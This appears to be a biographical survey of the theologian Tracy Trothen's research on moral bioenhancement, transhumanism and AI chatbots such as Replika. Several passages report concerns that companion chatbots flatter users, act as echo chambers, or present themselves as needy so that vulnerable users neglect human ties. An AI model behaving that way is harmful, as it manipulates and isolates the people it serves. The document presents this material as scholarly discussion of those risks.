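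Her own contribution is to ask whose virtues these are. Intersectional theology combines feminist, womanist, queer, liberation and disability theologies, among others, and studies how forms of disadvantage such as sexism and racism interact in one person's life. On this view, a virtue can be good for one person and bad for another. Theologians have traditionally treated pride as the basic sin, but Trothen, following the feminist theologian Valerie Saiving, argues that pride is mainly a sin of the privileged and that people at the margins more often have too little self-regard. A woman whose partner beats her seldom needs more empathy or self-sacrifice, though churches have too often recommended both. She may need to become more assertive, which a pill for "niceness" would make harder.

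Trothen then turns to the imago Dei. If the divine image consists in reason, people with severe dementia seem to have lost it, yet many still respond to hymns or the rosary. Dependence looks like a defect if the image consists in self-determination. She prefers the relational reading familiar from her work on athletes. On this view, God intended humans to be interdependent. She therefore calls an individualistic notion of moral enhancement, which would improve one person's character in isolation, an oxymoron.

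Her best example is a care-home resident with dementia who becomes violent. The obvious use of moral bioenhancement is to reduce the resident's aggression, but Trothen asks whether increasing the empathy of the staff and managers might be more therapeutic. The example shows how easily people assume that the person with the least power is the one who needs improving, though it doesn't show that staff should be given drugs.

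She concludes that moral bioenhancement is unwarranted for now, with possible exceptions, and that better education would do more good. Spiritual enhancement might also help, since researchers have linked spirituality to compassion for strangers. Her argument is less consistent here, because the means she considers include psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. If psilocybin makes people more altruistic by acting on the brain, most of her questions about oxytocin, such as who needs it and who decides, also apply to psilocybin.

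Trothen reports that Persson and Savulescu support moral enhancement mainly because they fear catastrophe. In their view, technology keeps giving more people the means of mass destruction, and cognitive enhancement would give them still more, while people's concern for each other stays about the same. They would therefore give safe moral enhancers to all children, much as governments add fluoride to water, and they argue that the resulting world would be more just and that everyone would be freer in it.

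This argument doesn't require agreement about every virtue. People who disagree about pride can still agree that fewer people should want to release a lethal virus. Education is slow and has not prevented wars, and it too teaches children somebody's idea of goodness. Interdependence may even support compulsion, because if my choices always affect others, my refusal of a safe drug that would make me less violent is not only my business. Trothen and her opponents agree that individual choice shouldn't settle the matter, but they disagree about whether anyone is fit to decide for everybody.

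Trothen's position is the stronger one at present. No existing drug reliably does what Persson and Savulescu need, and oxytocin could worsen a conflict because it biases people towards their in-group. A compulsory programme would also let governments, which own most of the weapons, choose which dispositions to strengthen. But these objections concern current drugs and institutions. The objection that different people need different virtues would still apply to better drugs, though it might support tailored treatment rather than none.

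In *Moral Bioenhancement from the Margins*, from the 2017 collection, Trothen allowed "cautious justification" for some moral bioenhancements but remained suspicious about whose voices were missing from the debate. She went a little further in a 2022 article with Michael Buttrey and Moira McQueen, where they concluded that such enhancements, if they become medically safe, may be theologically justifiable as a supplement to other kinds of moral improvement.

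In his part of that article, Buttrey argues that moral bioenhancement can't be both more reliable than moral education and no more restrictive of freedom. A drug can guarantee good behaviour only by taking away the chance to behave badly. A possible reply from Hughes is that some people have neurological limitations that keep them from living up to their own ideals. A drug that stopped someone's uncontrollable rage might make them both more reliable and more free. Trothen finds this the most persuasive case for moral bioenhancement but is still uneasy, because people tend to use the norms of their time to judge which brains are defective.

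The article appeared in *Ethics, Religion, and Spiritual Health*, a special issue of the journal Religions that Trothen and Mercer edited in 2022. Its 11 papers include one on the stress of military drone crews and one that uses Martin Luther's writings on pregnancy to defend life extension. Peters argues that superintelligence would not bring spiritual progress, because intelligence has no moral compass of its own. Mercer proposes cognitive therapy for people with enhanced minds, who don't exist yet but might feel estranged from their bodies or from ordinary humans. Trothen's paper is about the chatbot Replika, which is already in use. In their preface to the printed edition, Trothen and Mercer (2022) say that six of the chapters concern Christianity, so other religions get less attention, as they do in the textbook.

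### Is transhumanism a religion?

Mercer and Trothen's next book, under contract with Cambridge University Press, tries to classify transhumanism. Trothen's 2023 CV listed it as *Transhumanism as a New Religious Movement*, due in 2025. Scholars use "new religious movement" for a religious group of recent origin outside the established traditions. The tentative title is now the more cautious *Transhumanism and Faith*. The book seems not to have appeared by November 2026. They call it forthcoming in their own summary, and Trothen's profile at Queen's University, which includes another book from 2026, doesn't list it.

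In *"New" New Religious Movements*, on the AI and Faith website, Mercer and Trothen argue that transhumanism is a kind of faith, which they define as "an orientation of trust, hope, and ultimate concern", but so far probably not an organised new religious movement. Most transhumanists reject any religious affiliation, but they share a belief that technology will let humans transcend their limits, and they tell stories about human destiny that resemble stories of salvation. Influential thinkers serve as something like prophets, and manifestos as something like scripture. For some, meetings and practices have a devotional side.

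Against this, transhumanists side with mainstream science and organise through conferences, think tanks and online groups. They have no single charismatic leader, and they don't live apart from other people as members of the Peoples Temple did. Mercer and Trothen add that these markers are changing, because newer groups often exist mainly online. Some smaller groups arguably qualify as new religious movements, including the Church of Perpetual Life, the Turing Church and the Mormon and Christian transhumanist associations, but none represents transhumanism as a whole. Mercer sits on the academic advisory council of the Christian Transhumanist Association, so he is classifying a group he advises.

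The historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson had already argued that transhumanism is a "secularist faith" that turns religious themes and goals into secular ones while giving technology religious significance. Mercer and Trothen put more weight on how technology leads religious communities to rethink their doctrines. However, their definition of faith is so broad that it could also cover revolutionary socialism, which had prophets, manifestos and a story about the end of history. Still, as with sport, one can study what people hope for from a movement without deciding whether it is a religion.

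Mercer and Trothen describe five possible futures. Transhumanists might form one or more recognisable new religions, with doctrines and rituals. Existing religions might absorb transhumanist ideas, as Christian and Mormon transhumanists already do when they connect life extension with resurrection. A vaguer faith in technology might spread among people who never call it religious. Trothen has pursued this possibility in her work on AI with Randall Reed. Enhanced humans or AI systems might start religions. Mercer and Trothen give the example of the Church of Molt, which is for AI systems rather than people. The fifth future is some combination of these.

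The fifth pattern is the most likely to prove right, partly because it excludes so little. Mercer and Trothen say that examples of the other four already exist, and that they want to help readers recognise several patterns at once rather than predict which will prevail. To make a forecast that someone could check, they would have to say which pattern will grow fastest, and where. They are more definite about what religious communities should do. Corporations, armies and states are investing heavily in enhancement and AI for reasons that often have little to do with justice, and Mercer and Trothen think religious traditions can offer a counterweight through their commitment to each person's worth and their care for the vulnerable.

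## Artificial intelligence and spiritual needs, 2018 to 2026

Trothen co-chairs the Artificial Intelligence Unit of the American Academy of Religion, according to Queen's University. Atlantic School of Theology calls the group a seminar, which was probably its earlier form. Randall Reed, a professor of religious studies at Appalachian State University and later her co-author, has also co-chaired the seminar, according to the biography published with *Gaps in Our Understanding*.

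Trothen's own work on AI began when she saw that hardly anyone was asking about its spiritual effects. Ethicists were already writing about privacy, jobs and weapons, and had begun to ask how robots affect human relationships. She had spent years training people to notice spiritual distress in patients, and in *Replika* (2022) she applied that training to a chatbot.

Replika is an app that people talk to as a friend. Eugenia Kuyda developed it while grieving for her best friend, Roman Mazurenko, who had died in a car accident. She used his messages to program an early bot. The app launched in 2017, and by 2022 the company claimed on its website to have more than 10 million registered users. The company advertises the app as "Always on your side". A user chooses and names an avatar, chats with it by text or voice, and earns "coins" for signing in each day. Over time the software learns to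 talk more like the user.

Trothen judges Replika using the Spiritual Assessment and Intervention Model (Spiritual AIM), which Shields, Kestenbaum and Dunn set out in 2015. They hold that everyone needs meaning and direction, needs self-worth and belonging to a community, and needs to love and be loved, often through reconciliation after a relationship has broken. A crisis such as a terminal diagnosis tends to show which need is greatest, and the carer's role depends on that need. Trothen works out what each need requires and asks whether a companion chatbot could supply it. She doesn't assess any patients in the article.

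### What a chatbot might do for each need

Someone who lacks meaning and direction is often overwhelmed by large questions, such as why they are ill or who they are without their job. The carer acts as a guide, listening for the emotions behind the questions and asking how the person got through earlier losses. Trothen expects Replika to help only modestly with this need. It can keep the user company, suggest what they may be feeling, and encourage a plan they have already made, such as recording a video for a relative, but it is less likely to come up with the plan itself. When she asked Replika how it could help with spirituality, it offered tools for creating "a spirit of peace and harmony". When she asked what the tools were, the conversation went in circles.

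Trothen gives the example of a user who dislikes an aunt. Replika can learn this from earlier conversations, but a trained carer who knows the rest of the user's story might ask whether the user has transferred unresolved feelings about God to the aunt. Trothen also thinks Replika could leave a user with even more questions, because a person who is already unsure what makes human life valuable may start to wonder what they have been talking to.

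Replika offers the most to people who lack self-worth and belonging, and may also be most dangerous to them. They tend to blame themselves, sacrifice too much and fear being a burden. The carer tries to show them that they matter. These people usually turn conversations toward the other person, but Replika keeps asking about them, and they may confide more in it because they don't expect it to judge them. However, the app also sends messages that present it as having needs. Self-sacrifice is the habit these users most need to break, but they may feel obliged to look after the avatar and neglect human friends.

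People who struggle with reconciliation tend to blame others for broken relationships. They need a carer who will tell them the truth, kindly and more than once, and help them face the grief that often underlies anger. Trothen sees one advantage in software. A user can rage at Replika and it will still be there the next day, which may reassure someone who expects to be abandoned. But Replika is poor at telling users they are wrong, and it has only the information they give it. A man may describe himself to his avatar as gentle and then shout at his nurse. Trothen fears that Replika would strengthen his belief that he is blameless.

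### Why a mirror is not an "Other"

Trothen's theological objection to Replika is based on the imago Dei. She follows the theologian Mayra Rivera, who thinks Christians draw closer to God by authentically encountering people different from themselves. If each person reflects God in a unique way, people come to know God better by meeting different kinds of people. Replika comes to resemble its user, so someone who talks only to Replika mostly meets a version of themselves. Trothen therefore doubts that it can give anyone the experience of belonging to a community. The app added to the problem by offering only six avatars, all young, slim and able-bodied.

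She doesn't claim that every good relationship must be equal or human. Parents and small children don't give equally, and people love their animals. She also leaves open whether AI might bear the divine image. She values difference, so her argument depends on how a particular chatbot works, and she concedes that Replika's neural network contains fragments of other people's thoughts. This concession matters far more now because large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, learn from text by enormous numbers of people. A Baptist can use one to learn about a Buddhist view of grief. Its answers may still flatter the Baptist, but developers can reduce flattery. Trothen could reply that a wide range of opinions is still not another person, who has a life of their own and can be hurt. That is probably a better argument, but it no longer depends on the claim that a chatbot reflects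 its user.

Trothen concludes that Replika may help as a supplement to human relationships and spiritual care but should not replace them. Her evidence comes from two small studies. Vivian Ta and colleagues studied 66 users, mostly white men in the United States, and found that Replika eased loneliness and that almost all of them felt valued. Marita Skjuve and colleagues studied 18 users, who reported emotional benefits. Some of them connected more with other people, while others withdrew and relied on Replika. Neither team compared Replika with human support, so the studies give some reason to think that Replika can help but can't show whether a friend or a chaplain would have helped more.

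One of the journal's anonymous reviewers said the article felt "a bit like a setup". The reviewer objected that it judged Replika for a purpose its makers never intended and took the validity of Spiritual AIM for granted. The reviewer also said that a carer who applied the three needs by rote might seem like a bot. Trothen answered that companion chatbots can affect people spiritually whatever their purpose, and revised the text to stress that carers should use the model flexibly. This is a good answer to the complaint about purpose. Doctors have to ask whether painkillers cause addiction, even though drug companies don't intend them to. The complaint about validity is more serious, and in her next article Trothen acknowledged that Spiritual AIM "has not been empirically validated".

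### Newer chatbots, and two views of spiritual companions

The Replika article came out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and some of its criticisms describe much weaker technology than today's. A current chatbot could easily raise the question about the aunt. Trothen also qualified her statement that AI was less insightful than a carer, adding "at least not yet."

Her concern about vulnerable users has held up better. In *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care*, Winiger and colleagues (2026) cite data from advocacy and policy groups suggesting that a third of people in Britain use chatbots for mental health support. They report some evidence of benefit, but also concerns that prolonged use may worsen suicidal feelings or trigger psychotic episodes. Some of these episodes go well beyond the confusion Trothen had in mind, with users believing that the chatbot gives access to a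 hidden spiritual reality or is a spiritual being.

Winiger and colleagues also surveyed experts on spiritual care and AI in two rounds, of 102 and 83 people. About 95 per cent agreed that AI can already help with administrative and routine tasks, but only 42 per cent said the same of direct engagement with patients. The experts ranked loss of human connection as the greatest risk, and 46 per cent thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Like Trothen, they preferred AI that assists carers to AI that replaces them. These are a profession's opinions about its own work, and a trial with patients could still prove them wrong.

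In *Generative AI Cannot Replace a Spiritual Companion or Spiritual Advisor*, Wiseman (2024) is much harsher than Trothen, whose article he does not discuss. He argues that spiritual companionship requires two beings with bodies, because people communicate so much through gesture, tone and shared silence. He also thinks a language model, which predicts likely text, can offer little except clichés and errors. Companies that compete for users will want to please them, so a "personalised" companion may become an echo chamber just when the user needs a challenge. He accepts that the right person might get some limited benefit from such a tool, but doubts that anyone can define a safe supporting role for it.

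The point about clichés is the weakest of these. A model that predicts text doesn't have to give the most common advice, and current chatbots can elaborate and disagree. The echo chamber is a more serious worry. It gives new support to Trothen's argument about mirrors, since a company may find it profitable to flatter users even when its model could give a better answer. Trothen is less strict than Wiseman about bodies. She cites Diana Butler Bass, who notes that the Greek word *soma* can mean a social body as well as a physical one, so people who meet online may still form a community.

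Wiseman also mentions research by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano that counts somewhat against his argument. Users of companion bots said the relationships were good for their social health. Like the earlier studies of Replika, this research relies on users' self-reports.

Fraser Watts and Yorick Wilks are more hopeful. They think a computer could lead people through well-defined practices, such as the Ignatian Examen (a structured prayer that reviews the day) or a five-step method of forgiving someone, though they don't expect it to replace a human adviser. A personal companion could also learn its user's memories and beliefs over the years. It would be available at any hour, and some people might rather confess to a device than to someone they know.

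Wilks tested the idea twice. First, six churchgoers had spiritual conversations with what they believed was a computer, though a person was typing the replies. They rated the benefit at 4.8 out of 10 on average. Then 34 people, mostly not looking for spiritual help, tried a real language model, and the 13 who gave ratings put the benefit at 3.0. They found the model more humanlike than the churchgoers had found the hidden person. The groups were too small and too different to show whether the person or the model gave better replies. The first test also bears on Trothen's hopes for self-disclosure, because all the churchgoers who answered a question about it said there was nothing they could tell a computer that they couldn't tell a person.

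In practice Trothen is closer to Watts and Wilks than to Wiseman. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Spirituality* (2025), an article in the journal *Theology and Science*, similarly argues that a spiritual chatbot may promote growth if it balances encouragement with honesty, but should not act as pastor or priest.

### Technology for older adults

Two months after the Replika article, Trothen extended the argument to older people in *Intelligent Assistive Technology Ethics for Aging Adults* (2022). Intelligent assistive technology means AI devices that help people do what they would otherwise find difficult. One system uses a bathroom camera to detect when someone with dementia has not brushed their teeth, then reminds them with a recorded or synthetic voice. Paro, a robotic seal, responds to stroking. Mindy, a small humanoid robot, visits residents of Canadian retirement communities. After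 a pilot study, most of the residents asked to see it again.

Ethicists usually assess such devices by the four principles of bioethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Trothen keeps the principles but thinks people interpret them too individualistically. They tend to assume that an older person is best off living independently at home for as long as possible. For some people, loneliness or losing the chance to walk in the woods or hear music is a greater harm than giving up their own home. As in her work on athletes, she prefers to start from people's dependence on one another.

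The same device can help one person and hurt another. A reminder to eat may reassure one woman but make her neighbour think every day about what she can no longer do. A smart wheelchair might take a man back to the woods where he feels close to God. The robotic seal Paro may comfort people with dementia, but staff who encourage them to believe it is real may start treating them like children.

Trothen's most original concern is that angry care home residents could lose human contact because of the anger a carer should be helping them with. Residents who are hardest to get along with tend to drive carers away, and if a home is short of staff, they are the most likely to be left with a robot. She is less convincing when she worries that technology may remove the small mistakes through which people learn to forgive each other. A hearing aid may prevent a few misunderstandings between a father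 and daughter, but they will probably still have many other things to forgive.

Her main practical proposal is co-design, involving older people, including those with dementia, from the start of a product's development. She also wants buyers to ask whose good a device serves, since the companies that sell it have their own idea of what older people need. The three needs help designers and care homes ask better questions, but provide no way to rank the answers. If a camera keeps a woman safe at home but makes her ashamed, someone still has to decide whether to remove it. Trothen has also taken the subject to gerontologists. The University of Waterloo's *Tech, Spirituality, and Older Adults* announced her as a panellist at an international conference on ageing and spirituality.

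### The Model of the Special

In *Understanding Religion and Artificial Intelligence*, Reed and Trothen (2026) ask more broadly why people treat AI as more than a tool. The book has chapters on chatbots and on technology for older adults, the subjects of Trothen's two articles. Other chapters cover sport, self-driving cars, military drones, art, teaching, the use of AI to simulate humans, and whether AI might be conscious.

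They start from the work of Ann Taves, a scholar of religion. Taves thinks scholars have trouble defining religion partly because they confuse particular traditions, such as Christianity, with the categories they use to study experience. She proposes that they look instead at how people set certain things apart from everyday life, and calls these things "special". A special thing may be religious, like a relic, or non-religious, like a dead parent's watch that is special only to the family. Rituals and prohibitions are often signs that people regard something as special.

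Reed and Trothen turn this idea into their Model of the Special. In the model, AI's meaning can range from the mundane to the "Sacred and Demonic", and individuals, groups and cultures help to shape it. Elon Musk moved AI towards the demonic when he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns without understanding them, try to move it back towards the mundane.

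The book's cases include "deadbots", which imitate the dead, and Replika's origin is a good case for trying the model step by step. Mazurenko's text messages were ordinary while he was alive. His death made them special to one individual, Kuyda, because there would never be any more. When she used them to program a bot, some of that meaning passed to the software. A group then formed around the bot as thousands of people used it to say goodbye to him. The practice has since spread into the wider culture, and start-ups in Asia, Europe and North America now offer such bots, according to Scientific American.

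People can then come to see the same software differently. A widow who feels that her husband is present in the conversation sees it as closer to sacred. Her son may see it as closer to demonic, a machine imitating his father's voice. A therapist might make it almost mundane again by using it as an exercise. Two researchers who studied grieving users imagine patients working through their feelings with the bot and then discussing what they learned with a human therapist. The model focuses on people's perceptions because the code may be identical in all three cases.

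The model explains why a family might quarrel over a deadbot, but it doesn't show who is right. Trothen's earlier work is more useful for that. In the Replika article, she thought such a bot might help someone grieve and say goodbye, but could also help them pretend that death is not real. She thought the risks might outweigh the benefits in a culture that already denies death.

Reed and Trothen have also applied the idea to regulation, less successfully. They argue that people who want to restrict AI, including critics who insist it is only a parrot, set it apart much as religious prohibitions set apart sacred things. But governments also regulate lifts and pesticides, which hardly anyone considers sacred, and someone can want rules for AI simply because it might injure people.

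Scholars of religion have praised the book in endorsements for its publisher. Robert Geraci wrote that it helps readers anticipate the future "with wisdom and hope". Of the five endorsers, Mercer and Ted Peters had worked with Trothen on other books, and Kwok Pui Lan had planned an article with her, so independent reviews will be a better test of the book's quality.

### Views on AI harms, and present work

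Trothen mostly stresses harms that existing products can do to particular people, first among them isolation. She also worries about deception, though she thinks it matters whether users knowingly play along, as readers do with a novel, or have been misled. She repeats a warning from a European Parliament report that a robot's maker, or a hacker, could use people's attachment to the robot to take their money. She is also concerned about bias and unequal access, since many people can't afford the devices or the broadband they require.

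Trothen seems to have taken no public position on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, or on any particular law to regulate AI. She and Mercer discussed superintelligence in their textbook. She asks in the assistive technology article whether suitable bodies exist to oversee companies that monitor older people, and she cites a G7 commitment to involve marginalised groups in developing AI in the Replika article. All of this implies that companies need some outside supervision, but she does not say what form it should take.

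Trothen still holds her joint appointment at Queen's, where she teaches courses in the School of Religion on AI, biomedical ethics, and research and writing. She is an affiliate member of Ingenuity Labs, a research institute at the university. According to her Queen's CV, she joined the university's Centre for Neuroscience Studies in 2022 and Connected Minds, a joint programme with York University, in 2023.

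Trothen is now editing *Chatbots, LLMs, and Religion*, a special issue of the journal *Religions*, with Mercer and Reed. They have invited papers on chatbots in hospitals, prisons and the military, AI-written sermons and prayers, chatbots modelled on dead people, and how religious traditions might influence AI governance. The deadline is 31 May 2027.
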